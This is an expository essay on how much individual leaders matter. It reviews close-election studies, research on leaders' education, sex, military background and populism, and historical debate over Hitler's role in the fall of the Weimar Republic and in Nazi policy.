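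The design assumes that narrow winners and narrow losers are alike on average. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, showed that this holds under fairly weak conditions. Candidates may do all they can to win votes, as long as the result still depends partly on chance. A good campaign can raise a candidate's expected share from 47 to 50 percent, but it cannot guarantee 50.1 percent rather than 49.9. An official who adds just enough false ballots for his party to win can guarantee the result, which would make the comparison invalid.

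Researchers test the assumption by looking for jumps in things settled before the vote, such as a district's income or its previous representative's record. They also count the races on each side of a zero vote margin. If governing parties were rigging close results, they would have many more narrow wins than narrow losses.

US House elections failed the first kind of test in one study. Between 1942 and 2008, candidates who barely won had more money and experience than those who barely lost, were more often incumbents, and were usually the predicted winners. These differences were larger in the closest races.

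In 2015, Eggers, Fowler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 40,000 close races, including American state and mayoral elections and elections in other countries. They found it only in the post-war House. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one in twenty settings should look unbalanced by chance, so the House result may be a fluke. Their findings are good evidence for the design in general, but the best-known study of parties and policy uses data from the post-war House.

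### The pull of the middle voter

One theory implies that the winner of an election should not matter. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and each votes for the nearer candidate. If the candidates stand at 30 and 60, everyone above 45 votes for the second, who wins with 55 percent. The first can win by moving to 59, and the second can then win by moving to 58. They stop only when both reach 50, the position of the middle voter. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument famous in 1957. If it is right, both candidates offer the same policy, and the winner's own views do not affect it.

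The weak point of this argument is its assumption that candidates keep their promises. The economist Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that a politician who cares about policy has little reason to stay at 50 after winning, unless breaking his promise would make him lose later elections. If voters expect this, they will not believe moderate promises, and whoever wins will do what he prefers.

Lee, Moretti and Butler's *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004) tested these two accounts on the House between 1946 and 1995. It measured each member's record with a score from 0 to 100 given by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation that picks about 20 important votes in each two-year Congress. A higher score means a more liberal record.

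Democrats and Republicans were already known to vote differently, so they could not both stand at 50. Lee and colleagues asked whether fear of losing still pulls candidates partway to the middle. Nobody can observe what a politician would do without that fear, so the researchers looked for cases where the fear changed.

A party that barely wins a seat has an advantage at the next election because it holds the seat. Its next candidate can be more partisan, and the challenger has more reason to be moderate. If a Democrat barely wins in 1992, the district's representative in 1995–96 should therefore be more liberal, both because the representative is more likely to be a Democrat and because a candidate of either party should stand further to the left. Lee and colleagues calculated how much of the difference came from each effect, using the 915 races in which the Democrat received between 48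 and 52 percent of the vote.

| What they measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gap between narrowly elected Democrats and narrowly elected Republicans in the Congress just after the race | 47.6 points |
| Extra chance that a Democrat wins the next election if a Democrat barely won this one | 48 percentage points |
| Effect of the party being more likely to hold the seat (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 points |
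| Total effect of a narrow Democratic win on the score one Congress later | 21.2 points |
| Remainder, due to candidates changing their positions | −1.6 points |

The remainder is close to zero and has the wrong sign for Downs's argument. Its standard error is about 2 points, so the data are consistent with a pull towards the middle of about 2 points at most, while the gap between the parties is nearly 48 points. In the paper's terms, voters "elect" policies by choosing between two candidates with fixed views, and do not "affect" what those candidates do. Lee and colleagues found the same result with other measures of members' votes. Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, confirmed it with newer methods and elections up to 2012.

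The doubts about narrow winners in the House apply directly to these figures. Lee and colleagues checked whether districts' voting records already differed before the close race, and found a gap of 3.5 points. But the standard error was 5.6, so the true gap could be as large as 14 points, more than half of the total effect they were measuring. The split between the two causes is therefore less certain than the replications suggest. The gap between the parties is more certain, because senators from the same state but different parties also vote very differently, although they answer to the same voters.

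A member's voting record is also limited evidence about the course of a nation, because each representative has only one of 435 votes. Replacing a Republican with a Democrat changes the district's voting record far more often than it changes a law. The record can also reflect pressure from party leaders, donors or the voters who choose the party's candidates, as well as the member's own values. Lee and colleagues did not study where candidates' preferences came from.

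### Mayors and municipalities

Mayors and local councils run budgets, so they are a better test of whether the winner changes what a government does. Studies of close local elections have reached different results. Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko (2009), Elisabeth Gerber and Daniel Hopkins (2011), and Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and Christopher Warshaw (2016) studied American cities, while Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2008) studied Swedish municipalities.

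| Study | Where | Effect of the winning party |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and Gyourko | US cities | None detected on the size of the budget, how the city divided it, or crime |
| Gerber and Hopkins | US cities | Democratic mayors spent a smaller share on public safety, with no difference in taxes or social policy |
| de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw | US cities | Democratic mayors spent more and borrowed more |
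| Pettersson-Lidbom | Swedish municipalities | Left-wing majorities taxed and spent 2–3 percent more and employed about 4 percent more people |

One explanation for the different results in American cities and Swedish municipalities is that American mayors have less power. They share many decisions with state and federal governments, and Gerber and Hopkins found that the mayor's party made a difference in public safety, where cities have the most discretion. A Swedish municipality sets its own income tax rate and runs large welfare services, and an election there decides control of the whole council instead of one office. This fits studies of national leaders, which find that a change of leader matters less when leaders are more constrained.

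Ferreira and Gyourko preferred another explanation. People who live in the same American city tend to be alike, partly because those who dislike its taxes and services can move to a neighboring one. Both parties therefore face voters who want similar things, so Downs's argument applies better to cities than to Congress.

Differences in precision may explain some of the disagreement. The Swedish effect is only 2–3 percent of the budget, and a study with few close races could easily miss an effect of that size. The later American result suggests that the first American study did miss an effect, although the parties have also moved further apart since the earlier elections in these samples. Overall, the local evidence points to a modest effect of party that depends on how much the office controls.

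### A change of national government

National leaders have tools that mayors lack, such as trade and monetary policy. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) applied the close-election design to 2,488 presidential and parliamentary elections in 201 countries and territories between 1946 and 2018. It compared elections that the governing side narrowly lost with those it narrowly won, rather than comparing left with right.

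For each election, they subtracted an outcome's value in the year before the vote from its average over the next four years. They expressed the effect of a defeat in standard deviations so that they could compare outcomes such as inflation and trade. If changes in the outcome follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations would move a country from 50th to about 40th in a ranking of 100.

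| Outcome after the governing side lost | Effect (standard deviations) | Chance of a result this strong if defeats made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Index of economic performance (the next four rows combined) | 0.27 better | 0.3% |
| Inflation | 0.43 lower | 1.2% |
| Trade as a share of the economy | 0.25 higher | 2.8% |
| Unemployment | 0.22 lower | 10% |
| Growth in income per head | 0.04 higher | 84% |
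| Human development (income, schooling and life expectancy) | 0.20 higher | 17% |
| Quality of democracy, as rated by experts | 0.19 higher | 4.3% |

The benefits built up over about three years, so they were not just a brief boost after the election. Marx and colleagues found no jump in the number of elections at a vote margin of zero, which suggests that governments were not fixing close results. They did find a jump among elections that experts rated as unfair, but leaving these out did not change the main findings.

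The near-zero effect on growth is consistent with what happened after democratic leaders died, but it does not prove that who wins has no effect on growth. The range of uncertainty runs from about −0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations, and the average can hide gains under some new governments and losses under others. The overall results are an improvement only if more trade and less inflation are good for a country, which is usually but not always true.

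Narrowly re-elected governments may also be unusually weak, which would make their challengers look better by comparison. Marx and colleagues therefore looked at governments that had bad luck with oil prices, because such governments might face a close race without having governed badly. Replacing them still helped, by 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations. This benefit is smaller, and probably a better guide to the effect of a typical change of government.

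Marx and colleagues found little sign that the gains came from electing a different kind of person. Narrowly elected challengers were not reliably more left-wing, more populist or younger than the incumbents who narrowly survived. They did not seem more able either, judging by how their vote changed at the next election, though this is a rough measure of ability. The benefit was also about the same (0.22 standard deviations) whether the sitting leader was on the ballot or the party had put up somebody new. This suggests the problem was how long the party had been in power rather than who led it.

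Marx and colleagues give two explanations instead. The first is that new governments correct whatever has gone wrong. They changed taxes, spending and debt more than re-elected governments did, but in no consistent direction. Where inflation had been high, it fell sharply after an incumbent lost, and where it had been low, it hardly fell at all. The second is that new leaders still have a reputation to earn, which may be why experts judged new governments to be less corrupt, and why the gap widened during the term. On this account, a country gains from voters' power to dismiss a government, and almost any competent challenger would bring that gain, even one no better than the incumbent.

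The benefit was 0.33 standard deviations where courts and parliaments put weaker checks on the leader and 0.15 where the checks were stronger. Weber would have expected a difference in this direction, but chance would produce one that large about a third of the time.

### Candidates who tied despite a handicap

Many researchers have used close elections to study the effects of the winner's sex, education or career, as well as party. Marshall (2024), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, argues that these studies do not isolate the effect of the characteristic they examine. Comparing close races makes the places alike but not the candidates. If voters hold a characteristic against a candidate and the race is still a tie, that candidate must have had other advantages, which Marshall calls compensating differentials.

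Suppose prejudice lowers a woman's vote share by 4 points, and each extra unit of skill raises any candidate's share by 2 points. A woman who ties with a man must then have, on average, two more units of skill. If each unit of skill adds 0.3 percentage points to a town's growth, towns that narrowly elected women will grow 0.6 points faster than towns that narrowly elected men, even if a mayor's sex has no effect on how they govern. More data will not remove this bias, because the women who tie will still be more skilled than the men they tie with.

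The estimate is reliable only if voters are indifferent to the trait, or if the qualities that make up for lacking it have no effect on the outcome. Both conditions are hard to believe when the trait is ability. The same problem affects studies of national leaders' careers. Shi, Xi and Yao (2022), in *Varieties of Experiences*, used elections won by less than 5 percent as one test of whether leaders with varied public service are better for growth, but a novice who nearly ties with a veteran probably has some other appeal to voters.

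The same problem applies to party. In a conservative district, a Democrat who ties is likely to be more moderate or more personally popular than most Democrats. The 47.6-point gap in the House is therefore between Democrats and Republicans who could tie in the same district, and the parties as a whole may be further apart. According to *Seeing like a District*, a later paper that builds on Marshall's, the close-election design does nothing to separate the trait of interest from a politician's other traits, and the processes that decide who runs and which races are close can make them harder to separate.

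Close elections can still show the combined effect of everything that comes with a winning candidate. If a district narrowly elects a Democrat, that includes the candidate's party, character, allies and staff. Voters and parties often need to know this combined effect, but a researcher can't use it alone to tell whether a leader's values matter, because it doesn't separate the effect of values from the rest.

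### Parties are easier to study than persons

The design works for parties because hundreds of districts have nearly tied between a Democrat and a Republican, and averaging over them removes the luck of any one race. A person usually appears in only a few close races, and in only one for national office. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 with 271 electoral votes to Al Gore's 266. That election is one of hundreds of close ones in the data of Marx and colleagues, which can be used to estimate the average effect of a governing party's defeat, but not how Gore would have responded to the attacks of September 2001. Answering that question requires the method Lebow proposed for Gorbachev's rivals, which starts from what the alternative leader had said and done.

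Nominees in a close race have also passed a selection process that removes most unusual people, since each has won the support of a party and roughly half of the voters. Comparing them therefore gives little evidence of how much a country might change under someone whom neither a party nor an electorate would have accepted.

Studies of close elections leave out almost all rulers who face no real election. Of the elections that Marx and colleagues studied, 59 percent took place in democracies, compared with 84 percent of those decided by less than five points. Researchers can learn something about unconstrained rulers from deaths, assassinations and royal births, but not from close elections, because rulers like Stalin and Mao never ran in an election they could lose.

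## Whether ability or values make the difference

When a country's growth or spending changes under a new ruler, the new ruler usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. He may be more skilled, more experienced or healthier. He may also depend on different backers, such as the army instead of the landowners, or want something different for the country. Growth figures alone are rarely enough to tell which of these differences caused the change.

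The invented figures below show the difficulty. Each ruler wants either prosperity or military power, and is either good or bad at getting it.

| Ruler | Growth compared with normal | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, wants prosperity | 2 points higher | No change |
| Unskilled, wants prosperity | 1 point lower | No change |
| Skilled, wants military power | 1 point lower | Doubles |
| Unskilled, wants military power | 2 points lower | Grows by a fifth |

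Growth could be one point below normal under both an incompetent moderniser and a competent militarist, with only the size of the army to distinguish them. A ruler's aims affect what he tries to do, and his ability mostly affects how well he does it. Evidence about aims therefore has to come from outcomes whose value people dispute, such as the size of the army.

A ruler's aims probably made the difference if he stated them before he had power, his likely replacements did not share them, the country then moved in that direction, and he kept pursuing them after he learned of the harm they caused. The evidence is stronger if the policy brought him no votes, money or safety, because self-interest then cannot explain it.

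### Chance and aims in lesser offices

The cleanest evidence that politicians' own preferences affect what they do comes from studies of people with much less power than a national ruler. Krcmaric and colleagues describe several of these studies.

Ebonya Washington (2008) compared members of the US Congress who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. A child's sex is close to random and does not make the parent a more capable legislator. Washington found that having daughters strongly affected how members voted. The comparison is imperfect because couples who keep having children until they have a son will have more daughters than other couples with families of the same size. Researchers who later extended the work to other Congresses found a much weaker pattern.

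Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo (2004) studied village councils in India, where a rule reserves a third of headships for women and assigns the reserved villages at random. Female heads invested more in the public goods that mattered most to women. A difference in ability would not explain why female and male heads spent on different things, but self-interest might, if women voters expected more from a female head.

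David Broockman (2013) ran an experiment that excluded votes as a motive. Black legislators in the United States were more likely than white ones to answer requests from black people who lived outside their districts and could not vote for them. The experiment shows that legislators acted on a preference when they had almost nothing to gain. It does not show how much a politician would sacrifice for a principle, because answering a letter takes little effort.

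Nobody assigns presidents to countries at random, so researchers who study national leaders have to rely on weaker comparisons.

### Education

Researchers most often measure a leader's ability by education. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011), Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol extended Jones and Olken's study of deaths in office to more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, and counted terminal illness as well as sudden death. They estimated that growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after a country lost a leader with a postgraduate qualification and by 0.05 points after it lost one without (figures reprinted in the blog post *Do educated leaders matter?*, 2011).

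A country can lose experience, stable staff and certainty about policy whenever its leader changes, as Marx and colleagues point out, but those losses should also follow the death of an uneducated leader, so the comparison accounts for them. Reverse causation is also unlikely, because a slump cannot change a sitting president's education, and illness determines when he leaves.

Selection is harder to rule out, since postgraduate degrees aren't randomly assigned. Leaders who have them tend to come from richer families and to have had different careers from other leaders. They also govern different kinds of countries. Besley and Reynal-Querol, in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, studied more than 1,400 leaders and found that democracies were around 20 percent more likely than autocracies to choose highly educated ones.

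In Jones and Olken's study, the average change in growth after a leader's death was 0.9 points worse in democracies than in autocracies, although that gap could be chance. Suppose 60 percent of the educated leaders who died led democracies, against 40 percent of the others. Regime type alone would then produce a gap of 0.18 points between the two groups (0.2 × 0.9). Besley and colleagues estimated a gap of about 0.66 points, so regime type could account for perhaps a quarter of it, but probably not all of it.

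Other researchers have not found that education helps much. According to Krcmaric and colleagues, Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016) used natural experiments and close elections to compare politicians with and without a college degree, and found little or no difference across many outcomes and types of leader. Axel Dreher and co-authors (2009) described the link between leaders' education and growth as "not robust".

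Even if the link is real, it may not reflect ability. Krcmaric and colleagues imagine a leader with a graduate degree in economics from an American university. Some researchers would treat the degree as a sign of general competence, and others as technical training. Still others would expect the leader to have picked up free-market beliefs, or a preference for democracy from living in the United States.

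Thomas Gift and Daniel Krcmaric (2017) found that countries were more likely to democratise under leaders who had studied in the West. If Western universities taught those leaders to value democracy, education changed their aims. Young people who already favoured democracy might have been more likely to study there, but Gift and Krcmaric found from surveys of students abroad and statements by foreign leaders that a preference for democracy did not necessarily drive the choice.

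Ability therefore probably explains part of Besley and colleagues' result, but the result cannot show that ability explains all of it. The study of inbred European monarchs is better evidence on ability, because inbreeding lowered rulers' mental capacity regardless of their aims.

### Queens and war

In *Queens*, Dube and Harish (2020) studied the effect of a ruler's sex, which rulers did not choose, by asking whether European states between the 15th and 20th centuries fought fewer wars under queens than under kings.

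A simple comparison could mislead, because a country at war might have avoided having a queen. Dube and Harish therefore used the sex of the previous monarch's firstborn child as an instrument. In most of these monarchies a son inherited before a daughter. If a king had three children who all survived and the eldest was a boy, no daughter could inherit. If the eldest was a girl, she inherited only if the other two were also girls, which happens one time in four. The sex of the first child therefore affected the chance of a queen, and nobody could control it.

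The calculation then works as it did for inbred monarchs. If queens followed 30 percent of firstborn girls and 10 percent of firstborn boys, and the countries were at war in 44 and 40 percent of years respectively, the estimated effect of a queen would be 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percentage points more years at war. (These figures only illustrate the method.)

Dube and Harish also used the presence of a sister among previous monarchs' siblings as an instrument, since a monarch who died childless might leave the throne to her. Large royal families had more sisters but also more brothers with claims to the throne, so the comparison has to allow for family size.

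States ruled by queens fought more wars than states ruled by kings, but this does not show that queens wanted war more. Unmarried queens were more likely than unmarried kings to be attacked, which suggests that neighbours thought them weak. Married queens were more likely than married kings to attack. Dube and Harish explain this by saying that queens more often enlisted their husbands to help them rule, and that a couple could manage a war that one person could not.

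A firstborn girl could also cause war by putting the succession in doubt. When Charles VI of Austria died in 1740 without a surviving son, Frederick the Great invaded the province of Silesia within two months, although other rulers had promised to recognise Charles's daughter Maria Theresa as heir. Wars like this one happened because a woman inherited, but they are not evidence of what she wanted.

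The finding is good evidence that who sat on the throne affected war. It suggests that rivals' perceptions and a monarch's capacity to govern mattered more than values. The effect may be limited to that period. Krcmaric and colleagues cite a study by Michael Koch and Sarah Fulton (2011), which found that having a woman as head of government had no effect on conflict between modern states.

### Soldiers, rebels and children of war

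*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, examines the earlier lives of more than 2,000 leaders since 1875 to find which backgrounds were associated with the use of military force. According to Krcmaric and colleagues, the most war-prone leaders had military training but no combat experience. Such leaders are likely to consider themselves experts on war without having faced its dangers. Former rebels were also more likely to start international disputes, and a related study found them more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Higher education made no difference.

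Selection is a serious problem here because people largely choose these experiences. Someone who joins a rebellion probably already tolerates risk, and only successful rebels become rulers. These rulers also often govern countries just out of civil war, with hostile neighbours and unpaid armies, where any ruler might end up in more disputes. An officer with no combat record may have become leader through a coup, in which case the lack of constraints on him could matter more than his training.

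Krcmaric and colleagues suggest a better test, comparing conscripts who were sent to fight with people who were just too young to serve. The two groups would differ in experience but not in their liking for military life. Few people in either group become heads of government, so the test is easier to run on legislators.

Childhood experiences avoid part of the problem, since children do not choose them. Horowitz and his co-authors examined parental divorce, childhood poverty, birth order and childhood exposure to war. Only exposure to war seemed to matter, and Ellis later argued that it makes leaders more willing to take risks as adults. If none of the four mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold, so the result needs confirming with other data. Countries where many children live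 through war also tend to have more wars later, regardless of who governs them.

Horowitz and his co-authors found that older leaders were more likely to enter conflicts, and they attributed this to a wish to secure a legacy while there was still time, which would make it an effect of the leaders' aims. But older leaders also tend to have more experience, and an American study found that presidents became less likely to use force as their terms went on, presumably because they had learned from earlier crises. These findings show that some backgrounds help to predict war, but not whether leaders with those backgrounds wanted war more, understood it less, or faced it more often.

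### Personality ratings

Other researchers have tried to measure leaders' characters directly. Maryann Gallagher and Susan Allen (2014), in *Presidential Personality*, used biographers' and other experts' ratings of American presidents on a standard psychological questionnaire. They found that presidents who scored high on excitement seeking were more likely to use military force when an opportunity arose, and those who scored high on openness to action were less predictable.

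Excitement seeking is part of a person's temperament, not an ability or an aim, and it affects how much risk someone will accept to get what they want. Two presidents equally hostile to communism might therefore respond differently to the same crisis.

The number of cases is smaller than it looks, because each president has only one score for excitement seeking, however many opportunities he had to use force, and there have been few presidents in the modern period. If one or two of them had unusually violent terms for other reasons, their scores would appear to explain the violence.

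Hindsight may be a bigger problem. If raters unconsciously added two points to the score of any president who ordered an invasion, the ratings would seem to predict war even if temperament had no effect on it. The experts were asked to judge each president as he was before he took office, which helps, but they could not forget what he did afterwards.

The same doubt applies to dictators. In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared expert ratings of autocratic leaders with ratings of other politicians. The autocrats scored lower on agreeableness and higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. People with these traits may seek unlimited power, or power may have made the autocrats worse. Experts may also infer a cruel personality from a cruel record, or rate a leader more harshly because they dislike his politics. A fairer test would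 have experts rate material from before the leader was famous, without knowing his name.

These ratings are a better measure of values than a university degree is, since someone who scores high on psychopathy presumably cares little about other people's suffering. But if a leader's rating is based on the suffering he caused, using it to explain that suffering is circular.

### Party and war

Party is another rough measure of a leader's aims, and it is known before the leader takes office. In *Is There a War Party?*, Andrew Bertoli, Allan Dafoe and Robert Trager (2019) studied how changes of party and the left-right divide affect international conflict. Krcmaric and colleagues note that close elections, an obvious way to study this question, are rare for national leaders, and wars are rare too.

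A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 5 percent of left-wing governments and 10 percent of right-wing ones would start a serious military dispute during their terms. The number of elections needed on each side, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent threshold, is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances. With 0.05 and 0.10 this gives about 430 on each side, or 860 near-ties between left and right. Marx and colleagues had only 2,488 national elections of every kind and margin. A study of close national elections could therefore easily miss a doubling of the risk.

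A difference would also be hard to interpret. Rival states sometimes test a new leader, so a country may face more conflict after a change of party even if the new government's aims are no more warlike than the old one's. And as Marshall's objection implies, a right-wing candidate who ties with a left-wing one may differ from him in ways other than politics.

### Populists

Populist leaders are a useful case because many promise a particular change of direction. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) classified nearly 1,500 leaders of 60 large countries since 1900. They counted a leader as populist if he divided society into "the people" and "the elites" and claimed that he alone represented the people. Using 770 books, chapters and articles, they found 51 leaders who clearly fit, about evenly split between left and right.

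Populists often take office after an economic crisis, so Funke and colleagues compared each populist-led country with a weighted blend of other countries that had no populist leader at the time. According to Schularick's slides on the method, it uses the weights that make the blend's characteristics as close as possible to the country's before the populist arrived.

For example, suppose a country's economy grew by 3 percent a year in one decade and 1 percent in the next, and then a populist won power. Over the same decades, Country A grew by 2 percent a year and then not at all, while Country B grew by 5 percent and then 3 percent. A blend of two-thirds A and one-third B grew by 3 percent and then 1 percent, matching the populist's country. If A's income rises by 30 percent in the 15 years after the populist wins and B's rises by 60 percent, the blend's rises by 40 percent. If income in the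 populist's country rises by only 26 percent, it ends up 10 percent below the blend (1.26 ÷ 1.40 = 0.90).

Funke and colleagues estimated that 15 years after a populist took power, GDP per capita was on average 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of about 0.7 points of growth a year. In an article for ProMarket, they wrote that a simpler comparison of growth under populists with the country's usual growth and with world growth gave a loss of about one point a year, which would add up to 14 percent. The difference suggests that some of the apparent harm came from the conditions in which populists took power.

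The blend removes this bias only if the countries would have kept growing alike without a populist. A banking crisis or a deep loss of trust in government might bring a populist to power and also slow growth for years. Funke and colleagues therefore also matched countries on their history of crises and the quality of their institutions. They ran placebo tests too, in which they pretended that a populist had arrived in another year or country. These checks make reverse causation less likely, but no test can show that the blend captured everything that mattered.

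Hindsight could affect the choice of cases, since scholars may write more about the populism of leaders who ruined their economies. To limit this, Funke and colleagues ignored economic results when they classified leaders. They included Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Viktor Orbán of Hungary, who pursued business-friendly policies. Their main results also held with other researchers' lists of populists, though those researchers also knew how the economies had fared.

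The lost income is weak evidence about values. Populists do not promise to make their countries poorer, and the loss might come from bad economic judgement, unqualified officials or the conflict with courts and newspapers that often follows their election. Leaders are classed as populist by how they talk about the people and the elites, which may not match what they want. The average populist also governs for only about eight years, so much of a 15-year comparison covers later governments.

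Trade is better evidence. Funke and colleagues found that trade and financial links with other countries declined under populists, which they took as a sign that populists often keep their promises of economic nationalism. The leader announces a disputed aim and the country moves in that direction, as one would expect if leaders' aims matter. But some of the decline may come from foreign investors leaving because they distrust the government. And in a country angry about imports, the populist's rival might have promised tariffs too, so the difference the populist made depends on the rival's programme as much as the populist's own.

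An average over 51 populist leaders cannot include each rival's programme, or what each leader knew when he made his decisions. Krcmaric and colleagues recommend checking statistical findings against leaders' diaries, speeches, memoirs and notes from meetings. They think there is reason to doubt a trait that seems to explain what leaders did if none of them ever mentions it. Leaders also lie about their motives, most of all in memoirs. A leader's private instructions are usually more reliable, because he needs his subordinates to understand what he really wants.

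## Hitler, the war and the Holocaust

Adolf Hitler published his aims years before he took office, and the men around him left a large record of theirs, so historians can study his case in far more detail than an average over 51 populists allows. People who ask what would have happened without him are usually asking several questions at once: whether the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, would have collapsed, whether the Nazis would have taken power in 1933, whether Germany would have gone to war in 1939 and attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, and whether it would have murdered Europe's Jews. Hitler was more necessary to some of these events than to others.

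### The end of the republic

Parliamentary government began to fail while the Nazis were still a fringe party. According to a New York Review of Books review of the historian Henry Ashby Turner's book on January 1933, General Kurt von Schleicher, the army's go-between with the politicians, found a way around a deadlocked parliament in 1930, which was for the president to choose a chancellor and let him govern by emergency decree. Heinrich Brüning formed the first such cabinet that spring, when the Nazis had won less than 3 percent of the vote in the last national election. In 1932 another chancellor, Franz von Papen, deposed the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state.

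Hitler made the Weimar Republic harder to rescue, but it could easily have fallen without him. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats, and neither would support a democratic cabinet. But the president's advisers were already looking for an alternative to parliament. *No Hitler, No Holocaust (again)* (Rosenfeld, 2013) reprints an interview in which Volker Ullrich, a biographer of Hitler, said that Germany without Hitler might have had an authoritarian government directed largely by the military.

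### What Hitler's speeches achieved

The Nazi vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932, and many historians give much of the credit to Hitler's oratory. Selb and Munzert (2018) tested this claim in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*. They identified 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933. They estimated that at least 4.5 million people attended, and compared election results across about 1,000 counties and boroughs.

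The party chose where Hitler spoke, so simply comparing places he visited with places he didn't would mislead. He went more often to populous areas and, from 1932, to places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely a visit was in each county, matched each visited county with an unvisited one where a visit had been about equally likely, and compared how the vote changed in each pair. If the Nazi share rose by 20 points in the visited county and by 19 in its match, the estimated effect of the visit would be one point. They excluded counties close to a visited area because the speech might have influenced voters there too.

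Most estimates of the speeches' effect on the Nazi vote were within one percentage point of zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, its vote grew slightly less in the counties Hitler visited than in the matched counties he did not. Neither the number of speeches nor the size of the crowds made a consistent difference. The one clear exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, which Hitler lost to President Paul von Hindenburg. The campaign lasted six days, Hindenburg did not campaign in person, and Hitler flew to 21 appearances. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*, those appearances won him an extra one or two percentage points in the areas where he spoke.

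Other Nazi campaigning may have worked better. *Going Viral* (2025), a study of Hamburg, reports that mass marches by Nazi supporters increased the party's vote on average, although they reduced it in some areas.

Selb and Munzert's design can detect the effect of a speech by Hitler but not the effect of having him as leader, because he led the party both in the counties he visited and in those he didn't. Their conclusion that the results cast doubt on the importance of charismatic leaders to populist movements therefore goes too far.

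The Nazi party might well have done worse without Hitler. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, argues that from the mid-1920s loyalty to Hitler was the party's only test of orthodoxy, which kept its rival factions together. In December 1932 Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation, resigned, and other members might have followed him. Hitler appealed in person to the regional party bosses, and they stayed loyal to him.

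### Four weeks in January 1933

The Nazi Party lost two million votes and 34 seats in the November 1932 election. It was also short of money, and the depression that had helped it grow was beginning to lift. On 1 January 1933, respected journals were calling Hitler a spent force, but he became chancellor on 30 January.

Turner attributes this reversal to luck and to the follies of a handful of men, chiefly Hindenburg, his son Oskar, his chief of staff Otto Meissner, Schleicher, Papen, and the Nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg. Papen had lost the chancellorship to Schleicher and wanted revenge. He met Hitler secretly in Cologne on 4 January, then told Hindenburg, falsely, that Hitler no longer insisted on being chancellor. Schleicher could have asked for a longer parliamentary recess, which might have kept him in office until the spring. Instead he resigned on 28 January, after Hindenburg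 refused to dissolve parliament. Papen told a conservative who warned him about Hitler that within two months "we'll have pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he'll squeal".

These men were eventful in Hook's sense, but not event-making. A less vengeful Papen or a more ambitious Schleicher could plausibly have kept Hitler out of power. Hitler contributed by refusing any post but the chancellorship, although many in his party were tired of waiting. A Nazi leader more willing to compromise might have settled for a few ministries under a conservative chancellor.

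Turner thinks the best alternative was a military regime with a general as chancellor, and that it would have prevented both the Second World War and the Holocaust. The reviewer was sceptical, partly because the Nationalists, who would have been the regime's main supporters, had been a centre of anti-Jewish feeling since their party programme of 1892. The generals would also have had to govern a country in which a third of voters had just chosen the Nazis. Turner's argument is much stronger on who became chancellor in January than on what Germany would have done over the next ten years.

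### Who made Nazi policy

In the 1970s and 1980s, historians disagreed about how much Hitler directed what his government did. Intentionalists such as Klaus Hildebrand held that his programme drove events. *Hitler and the Final Solution*, in the London Review of Books, describes some of them as seeing an unbroken chain of causes from the antisemitism he already showed in 1918. Functionalists such as Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat pointed to the rivalry between ministries, party offices, the SS (the party's own security force) and special commissioners, which fought over the same tasks and tried to outdo one another. Mommsen called Hitler a "weak dictator" and described a "cumulative radicalisation" that needed no master plan.

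Hitler's working habits support the functionalists. One of his adjutants recalled that Hitler usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading files, and thought many problems would solve themselves if nobody interfered. His cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October, the head of his chancellery begged for an audience to report on urgent matters that had piled up since early September. Kershaw knows of only one major policy document that Hitler wrote himself between 1933 and 1945, the 1936 economic memorandum, which Hitler gave to only two people at the time.

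Kershaw took his title from a February 1934 speech in which Werner Willikens, an agriculture official, told colleagues not to wait for orders. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything he wanted, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish.

The system worked in much this way in the parts of Poland that Germany annexed in 1939. Hitler told his governors there that he asked only that they be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to do this first. In 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Others worried about secrecy and thought Hitler should decide, but Greiser saw no need to ask because, he said, Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

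Kershaw agrees with the functionalists that Hitler rarely had to push for policies, because subordinates proposed them. He also accepts that much of the government's harshness came from their rivalry, ambition and greed. But he agrees with the intentionalists that the proposals all followed a direction Hitler had set. In Kershaw's terms, Hitler united the movement, spurred others to act in his name, and gave them permission. According to *Hopping in His Matchbox* in the London Review of Books, Hitler often watched a policy emerge from a subordinate and then adopted it as his own irrevocable decision.

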